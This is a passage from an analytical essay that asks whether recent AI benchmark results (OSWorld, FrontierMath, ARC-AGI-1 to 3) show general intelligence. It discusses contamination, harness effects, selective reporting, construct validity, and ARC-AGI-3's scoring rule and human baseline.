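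Both projects are now outdated because general-purpose models can operate software themselves. Microsoft's Word tasks took about six steps and half a minute, whereas OpenAI estimates that a typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes GPT-6 Astra about 40 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol 75 minutes. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, another general-purpose model, scored 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, close to Astra's result.

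This history weakens the idea that acting requires a separate kind of model. But specialised training may still be necessary, since OpenAI attributes some of Astra's progress to "targeted training for professional environments". A company can train a model to use hundreds of programs, as Microsoft did for Word, and the result would be a very useful collection of narrow skills.

"Large action model" has also become a loose label. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot arm controlled by connecting existing models for speech, vision and planning, without training a new one. The label describes what a system does, not how broad its abilities are or how it was built.

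### "AGI" in a single field

Some researchers apply the term AGI to systems for one field. This isn't contradictory in itself, because a general AI could work as a teacher, just as a person with general intelligence can. But evidence from the classroom alone could not show that the AI was general.

In *AGI*, a position paper on education, Latif, Mai and colleagues (2023) define AGI in the usual way, as broad ability that carries over from one field to another. They call ChatGPT and GPT-4 AGI tools, although elsewhere they describe them only as moving towards AGI. They discuss tutoring, marking and lesson planning, but don't test whether either model meets their definition. A good test would be whether a system can take on various educational tasks without special training for each, which is part of that definition.

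*Artificial General Intelligence for Medical Imaging Analysis* (2023) departs further from the usual meaning of AGI. It recommends adapting language models to medicine with specialist data and feedback from radiologists, because general models lack specialised knowledge. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, define AGI by success on varied tasks in many fields "without the need for additional training". By that standard, the need for medical retraining counts against calling these models AGI.

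In *Symbiotic Agents*, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025) describe "AGI-driven networks", mobile networks in which AI agents with broad reasoning abilities manage many functions. They built two kinds of agent and tested them on a small 5G network.

One agent helps to keep a customer's connection at a target speed. An ordinary controller does the fast work with this formula:

new share = current share + K × (target speed − current speed)

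The share is the percentage of radio capacity that the customer gets, and K determines how strongly the controller reacts. If the target is 20 megabits per second, the current speed is 12 and K is 0.75, the controller adds 6 percentage points to the share. When the controller takes more than two attempts on average to reach its target, the software gets a new K from a language model. The model receives up to ten earlier values and how well each worked. Its instructions are to keep raising K if that has helped, and otherwise to lower it.

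The typical error was 4.5 megabits per second when GPT-4o chose K, and also 4.5 when a person tuned K without a language model. A badly chosen K gave an error of 12.0, so the language model does save someone the work of tuning. But a model with only 3 billion weights did as well as GPT-4o, with an error of 4.4. If a model that small can match a far larger and broader one, doing well on this task is weak evidence of general intelligence.

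The other kind of agent bargains over how much speed each customer should get. In one example, a customer who wants low costs asks for 10 megabits per second, another who wants quality asks for 90, and they settle on 54. Before the bargaining starts, a conventional optimiser calculates a range that contains a fair answer and adds it to each agent's instructions. GPT-4o's average error was 9.0 without this range and 0.6 with it, while the optimiser's error on its own was 0.9 when well tuned. The combination also produces written explanations that may help the people who run the network, but most of its numerical accuracy comes from the optimiser.

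Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein describe their design as a way to bridge the gap towards AGI, so they don't claim to have reached it. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)-Native Wireless Systems* (2024) is a roadmap for networks with common sense and a model of the world. In papers like these, "AGI" mostly refers to an ambition for the field, and the papers aren't evidence that anyone has built AGI.

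### How a score can rise without general ability

Training on look-alike tasks, as in the Microsoft and Salesforce projects, can raise a model's score without making it more general. Contamination is a more extreme version, in which the test items themselves get into the training data. Suppose a model could solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but has memorised 25 of the answers. It gets those 25 right and 60% of the other 75, for a total of 70. The extra ten points don't measure how well it would do on new questions. Developers may not know that this has happened, because training text comes from much of the internet.

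A tuned harness can have a similar effect without changing the model, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Instructions can affect scores too. For FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI told Astra to reuse existing code, follow each project's conventions and avoid creating excessive test files. OpenAI says it didn't optimise these instructions for the test, and a customer could use the same ones. But in its notes, OpenAI mentions them only for Astra. Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of the test, and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%.

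Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change to the model or the harness. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at each of five effort settings, and luck typically moves a single result by two points. If the developer publishes the best of the five results, the published score will average about 62.3%. OpenAI's tables use the best result at any effort setting, so this effect could inflate their scores. It is far too small to explain why Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and Sol scored 18.1%, but it could decide which of two close rivals appears to lead.

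OpenAI also revised its launch figures after publishing them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* summarises a comparison of archived copies by Fortune, which found changes to five metrics:

- Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.
- The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.
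- Sol's score on the version of ExploitBench with recent software flaws went from 5.5% to 11.5%.
- Two Anthropic models' scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, went up.

These edits change how large Astra's advantage appears. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics went from about 10 points to 20, then to 15. On recent software flaws, Astra's score of 39.0% was seven times Sol's original score but about three and a half times its revised one. OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into reversing that revision, because the higher, revised score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

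Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. They also complained that OpenAI's documentation didn't even list the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a milder explanation, saying that model versions, harnesses and grading all keep changing in the last hours before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

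The five edits had mixed effects, although TNW thinks they mostly favoured OpenAI. Only the FrontierMath revision left Astra with a bigger lead than it had at first. The hallucination rate ended at its original value, and the other three changes reduced Astra's lead. Haste explains this pattern at least as well as manipulation does. Either way, a difference of a few points in a launch table is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

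### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. When validity is low, even a clean, honestly reported score can mislead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, 32% compared the models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

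When statistics are missing, readers often can't tell which reported differences are real. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, rightly points out that the missing statistics don't make every difference noise.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how a test can be narrower than its name suggests. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how it would handle the same mathematics with awkward numbers. They also found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from human exams or other existing sources, which makes contamination more likely. About a fifth required answers in a special format, so a model can fail on format even when its answer is right.

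In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, a model's rank on one should match its rank on other reasoning benchmarks better than its rank on tests of other capabilities, such as knowledge. Often, though, rankings on tests of different capabilities agreed about as well as rankings on tests of the same capability.

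The most striking case is BBQ, which uses questions about people from different social groups to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were more like their rankings on reasoning tests than their rankings on other bias tests. A model may therefore score better on "bias" mainly because it is better at working out the answers. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial launches.

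A general factor would produce the agreement seen between capability tests. But that agreement came from comparing models that developers had mostly built for general use, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model for one test. Microsoft's action model beat GPT-4o at Word tasks without screenshots, but that isn't evidence that it would also do better at chemistry.

### Mathematics

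The mathematical results of 2026 are much harder to explain away. Astra got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath and also helped to prove new theorems about prime numbers. A new theorem can't be in the training data, nobody can tune a harness to an unknown answer, and other people can check the proof line by line.

One theorem concerns how close together primes can be. Pairs such as 11 and 13 differ by only 2, but primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians want to know which small gaps occur infinitely often. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the limit to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The other theorem concerns unusually large gaps between neighbouring primes. Astra improved part of a formula for these gaps that had not changed for over 80 years.

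These theorems show skill at research mathematics, well beyond repeating known solutions. They are also stronger evidence of generality than a chess engine's victories, because the same model writes software, answers legal questions and operates a computer. Even if language models only recombine what they have read, that recombination can produce new theorems.

It is less certain that the ability extends beyond mathematics. As with the law exam, we can't assume a model has the other abilities a person with the same result would have.

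### Where answers can be checked

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, offered an explanation for such uneven results in its analysis of its 2025 competition. It argued that reasoning models can reliably master a task only when the underlying language model already has plenty of knowledge of the field and the task gives feedback that a program can check. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. On this view, a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge in a way that a person's does not, so success in mathematics is no reason to expect success in a field that fails either condition.

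The way developers train reasoning models makes this plausible, since reinforcement learning needs some means of telling good attempts from bad ones. The argument also makes a rough prediction, which is that new models should improve most where answers are easy to check. OpenAI's launch tables allow a first look at this:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
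| SRE-Bench (working out how a compiled program works) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers, graded by an AI model) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |

The three largest gains are in technical work with checkable answers, while scores in medicine and design barely changed. Software engineering is an exception, because its score also barely changed even though programs can test code. The table is only suggestive, since a ten-point gain may be much harder to achieve on one test than on another.

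The prime-number theorems also fit the argument, because the model could draw on a great deal of mathematicians' published work about gaps between primes, and a proof can be checked. That doesn't make the theorems less impressive, and many other tasks meet the same two conditions. Much office work can be partly checked. A program can confirm that a customer's record contains the right phone number, but not that a reply to an angry customer was tactful.

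The argument would be more useful if its supporters said in advance which fields a model has ample knowledge of. Otherwise they can attribute any success to the model knowing enough and any failure to it knowing too little. Astra's good results on the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain this way, because those puzzles are meant to leave a model with little relevant knowledge.

### A test of transfer

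To find out whether a gain on one kind of task reflects general ability, testers need to give the same model unrelated tasks without retuning it. The developer would have to freeze the weights and the harness before anyone chose the tasks. The model should get only the instructions a capable person would get, because if engineers rewrote them for each task, the result would partly measure the engineers' skill.

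Testers could try Microsoft's action model first on Excel, then on an unfamiliar website, and finally on a task that involves no software, such as planning a journey from a printed timetable. They would also have to test the model as it was before the special training, because only the difference between the two versions shows what the training added. Before training, Mistral-7B scored 0.0% at writing plans for Windows tasks, and a score that low may mean that its answers weren't the kind the test required. Giving both versions a few practice examples would separate that problem from a lack of ability.

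The tasks should vary in subject and in how the answers are judged. If a program could check every answer, a good result would fit the ARC Prize Foundation's argument as well as it fits general ability. Testers should also give the tasks to people and publish every result, including any scores that fell.

Independent testing of Astra comes closest to this, although it wasn't designed for the purpose. TNW reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. Astra gave false answers much less often than Sol on a test of knowledge, and scored about 80 points higher on long projects. Those points work like chess ratings, so an 80-point lead means judges would prefer Astra's work about 61% of the time. But Astra scored lower by a similar amount on a test weighted by economic value, and did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning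 over long documents. Both models scored 61 overall.

The result on long documents shows why a test's name is an unreliable guide to ability. On OpenAI's own test of very long inputs, which asks a model to find particular passages among similar ones, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%. Finding a passage is a different skill from reasoning about a whole document, and the large gain in the first didn't prevent a loss in the second. The two organisations may have used different harnesses and effort settings, so part of the difference could come from the setup. A proper transfer test would use the same harness and effort settings throughout.

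## Tests on unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure transfer directly, by giving AI systems unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without training. François Chollet released the first version in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has since released two more. Brockman cited GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the third as part of his case for the "AGI era".

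### Rules inferred from a few grids

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple made-up example, each first grid contains an empty box and a single coloured cell outside it, and each second grid shows the box filled with that colour. If the new grid has a red cell, the test-taker should fill the box with red. A harder task might have several boxes and coloured cells, and the test-taker would also have to work out from the examples which cell goes with which box.

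The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, shapes and space that psychologists call core knowledge. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. The tasks in ARC-AGI-2 combine more rules and steps than those in the first version. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

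*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved all of them. Two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some people can solve each task, but not how many tasks a typical person would solve.

The puzzles were much harder for computers. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75% at $200 per task, and 88% at more than $1,000, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). By November 2025, Google's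 Gemini 3 Pro could score 75% for 49 cents per task.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and ARC Prize put its cost at 20 cents per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by late December the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2 and its own harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

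### Practice on the old format

ARC Prize believes part of this rise came from practice. Its main clue is a chain of thought that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote during testing. The prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI tasks use for those numbers, so it must have picked up the code in training.

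The *ARC-AGI-3* report explains how a developer could turn such familiarity into a high score. A model generates puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the cycle until the model has attempted millions of puzzles. The private tasks would still be new to the model, but most would closely resemble puzzles it had attempted. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with the leading models, intentionally or not.

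The colour code doesn't prove much. Gemini could have learned it from the public tasks and years of online discussion about them, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't help anyone find a rule.

Systems built specially for the competition are better evidence that practice can replace general ability. NVIDIA's team won in 2025 with a model of only 4 billion weights, trained on generated puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 a year later, and that the winning entry scored 91.25%. Another model reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard with 76 million weights, about a hundredth as many as Microsoft's Word model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built, so these are narrow systems. A general model may have earned the same score by reasoning, but the score alone can't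 show that it did.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

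In one public game, cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. To win, the player must realise that a pattern in the top left corner is a target, then turn and dip the container to reproduce it. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed. By its fourth action, it had identified the key that turned the container, and two actions later it had detected the paint. It never combined the two facts, and it scored zero.

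The foundation designed the games to make practice less useful. It published only 25, which are easier than the rest and share few mechanics with them. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public tasks for every private one. The designers avoided existing video games and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether one short program could solve two games, because that would mean the games were too alike. A player who presses keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

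### The scoring rule

For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can reason between moves for as long as it likes without losing points. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, the scores work out like this:

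- A system that takes 10 actions scores (10 ÷ 10)², or 100%.
- A system that takes 20 actions scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%.
- A system that takes 100 actions scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%.

Because of the square, trial and error lowers a score sharply. In official tests of leading models, the foundation ends an attempt after five times the human number of actions, so the 1% case can't arise and the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

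The technical report is inconsistent about the maximum level score. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its prose gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation also limits a level score to 1.15, so the cap applies after squaring.

The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. Unfinished levels score zero. In the foundation's example of a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%.

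A second cap limits the game score to the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a system can't make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the early ones. The system that got stuck after three levels would still score 40% if it had needed half as many actions as people did, and a system that finished four of the five could score at most 66.7%. The total score is the plain average of the game scores.

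Extra credit on some levels can make up for slowness on others, though, so a total near 100% can include levels on which the system was slower than people. Suppose a system earns the full 1.15 on the first four levels but takes 12 actions on the fifth, where people took 10. Its score for the fifth level is 0.69, and its game score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.69) ÷ 15, or 99.8%. If the maximum level score were 1, the game score would be 89.8%.

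### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public. (The technical report's figure is 486, and it includes games that ARC Prize tested but didn't use.) Participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no more instructions than the models get, but they saw the game as a picture, whereas models receive each grid as text.

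About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. In its table for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 12 finished sp80.

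The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize found that this made luck too important, because in at least one level a blind early choice could rule out the best route. It switched to the median player's number and also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and models.

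This median includes only the people who completed the level. Two of the twelve players completed the last level of sp80, and under the foundation's rule for even numbers, the slower of the two sets the baseline. So the baseline on a late level is the pace of a typical successful player, who may be much better at such games than a typical person.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% means finishing every game at the pace of the successful players, which few people could do.

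But 48% may understate what people can do, because the average tester's score reflects patience as well as ability. Failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. With only $5 at stake, many testers probably gave up on a hard game to try an easier one.

### From below 1% to 100%

No leading model scored above 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that spring and found three common kinds of failure. The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. They mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. They also won levels without understanding why. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The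 first level didn't expose the mistake, but Opus relied on the same belief in the second level and never recovered.

Within eight months a model had scored 100%. The table shows official scores on the semi-private games. From September 2026, ARC Prize tested models in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long game.

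| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

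Faisal gives the later Standard scores. The foundation's results page lists one score for each model without naming the harness, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% must come from the Provider Adapter, since its Standard score was 81.2%. No model had a higher Standard score, so the 96.4% listed for GPT-6.1 Sol in September and the 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November must also be Provider Adapter scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.4% could have come from either harness.

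In June 2026 the foundation reworded the Standard harness's prompt to invite models to write notes for their next move, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have done slightly better with the new prompt, though hardly by enough to change the overall results.

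Success on the older puzzles did not carry over to the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The two tests are supposed to measure related abilities, so this gap is a good reason to doubt that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 reflected a general ability to handle new problems. However, part of the gap may come from the harness, because a model that answers a puzzle in one go doesn't need to remember earlier moves.

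### The harness dispute

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers reviewed the recorded games and found two problems with the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

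The researchers reran Sol on the public games with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move. The higher score isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder semi-private games.

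ARC Prize replied that, to keep the comparison fair, its official scores use the same set-up for every company, without special settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute was whether the foundation had used an older kind of connection that lacked some features available for Claude. If so, even the official comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was not fully equal.

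The foundation had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it had paid researchers to build general ones around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited only some games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues later took this approach much further with a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games with unchanged weights. However, the method reran every game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result, while human testers didn't get a second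 attempt.

OpenAI's two settings are different, because they contain no advice about games. Preserving a model's reasoning helps with any long task, and OpenAI's customers already use these settings. In September 2026 the foundation accepted that both set-ups answer a legitimate question and began reporting both scores. The results for Astra appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which varies the model's reasoning effort as well as the harness:

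| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost perfectly at every effort setting. In the Standard runs, which did not preserve its reasoning, more effort mostly helped, but Astra still did far worse even at maximum effort. The Standard runs also cost more at every effort setting. Astra could evidently learn the games, but it was bad at choosing and writing down everything it would need later.

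Astra's 99.9% required both the model's ability and a way for it to remember its own reasoning. Much the same settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, and on easier games, so the harness alone can't account for Astra's result. TNW therefore went too far in concluding from the figures above that the score came from the harness and not the model.

The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move and has to rely on notes, like a person with amnesia. The Standard harness has advantages for comparing models from different companies, because the models share an interface and outsiders can read their notes, whereas they can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. ARC Prize also argues that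 an AGI should be able to manage with notes alone, since the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but most people have never had to meet it, so failing it isn't strong evidence that a system falls short of human intelligence.

### Practice on similar games

The semi-private games protect against memorised solutions, but a developer can still generate thousands of new games in the same style and train a model on them. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries not to reward it, but can't inspect how commercial models were trained. Such games also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the player has won.

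The suspicion first arose about Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, about twenty times what Opus 4.8 had scored weeks earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this jump with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, where its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

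Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The puzzle that Opus 5 figured out immediately used familiar mechanics, so it may not have tested novelty. Two puzzles are also too few to establish which explanation is right.

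These results are for Opus 5 and can't be carried over to Astra. The best evidence that Astra learned during play is in its notes, which ARC Prize examined. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and an ordered list of moves. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several coloured arms and the order in which to extend and retract them. These details were specific to the game, so Astra must have worked them out while playing. But practice on similar games could have taught it how to explore efficiently and what kinds of rule to look for.

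People bring experience too. Most adults have played some video games, and ARC Prize didn't limit its testers to people who had never seen one. But a model can practise far more than a person. If it has practised on a million similar games, learning the next one in a few dozen moves is impressive but shows little about how it would cope with a kind of task it has never practised.

OpenAI offers some evidence from outside the ARC series. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and players have written a great deal about the first one. A better test would use an original game from designers with no connection to ARC-AGI, and compare a model's progress with that of first-time human players.

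### A failed prediction about efficiency

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. It thought that even a model that could finish the games might need far more exploration than a person. Early attempts fitted this view. The best entries in a 2025 preview competition searched through huge numbers of possible moves, and the winner scored 12.58%.

Astra's results contradicted the prediction. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline and beat the baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation now says leading models show something closer to an all-or-nothing pattern. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, and models that score badly never reach that point.

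This result should be taken seriously because the foundation stated its expectation in advance and built the scoring rule around it. Critics have long argued that language models need far more experience than people to learn anything new. That is no longer true of the best models in these games, if their training is not counted.

Counting actions is only one way to measure efficiency, however. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The electricity equivalent of the energy a human brain uses per game costs less than a tenth of a cent. The action count also leaves out the many moves a model can consider in its chain of thought before it makes one. People think before they move too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it means that Astra learned from little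 experience of each game by using a lot of computing. That computing doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, which concerns experience, but it would matter under Bennett's, which includes energy.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols. It used another to check its predictions against what happened. The foundation doesn't treat these runs as a comparison with people, because the human testers had no such tools.

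### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

The foundation describes Astra as a major step forward and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't call it AGI. The foundation follows Chollet's definition of AGI, which requires a much wider range of skills than ARC-AGI-3 covers. The games have fixed rules, a limited set of moves and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Few jobs are like that, because a new employee has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, goals that nobody has fully stated, and mistakes that come to light months later.

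This could look like an unfair change of standard, particularly because the foundation had been less cautious when models were failing. It introduced its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the gap between people and models proved that AGI had not arrived, closing the gap may seem to prove that it has.

The two claims are compatible, though. An AGI by the foundation's definition would have to learn these games as well as people do, but a system that learns them that well might still be unable to learn other things. ARC Prize had also said at the launch, before Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

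Astra's result removes one of the best arguments against the label. Until the summer of 2026, a sceptic could point to simple games that ordinary people learned in minutes and no leading model could play. Anyone who still thinks models can't learn new rules from a little experience now needs a different kind of task to show it, and such tasks may well exist. The foundation deliberately looks for them, so each new test in the series starts with something current models do badly. A low score at launch is therefore a poor guide to a model's overall ability. A high score later also reveals little about abilities the test doesn't measure.

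Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the combination of abilities its games require (finding goals, planning, memory and exploration) in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations and in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. If ARC Prize is right, ARC-AGI-3 measures abilities that are useful well beyond games. But this is so far an interpretation, and models that did very badly at the games had already solved open problems in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol did so with an official score of 7.8%, though its poor memory in the harness used for that score weakens it as a counterexample.

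The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. This raises a problem that the earlier tests avoided, because almost anyone can learn a simple game, but ordinary people may not be able to produce an original idea in a 90-minute session. Unless a panel of the public can pass the new test, a model's failure won't show that the model is below human level.

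## Experiments that alter familiar problems

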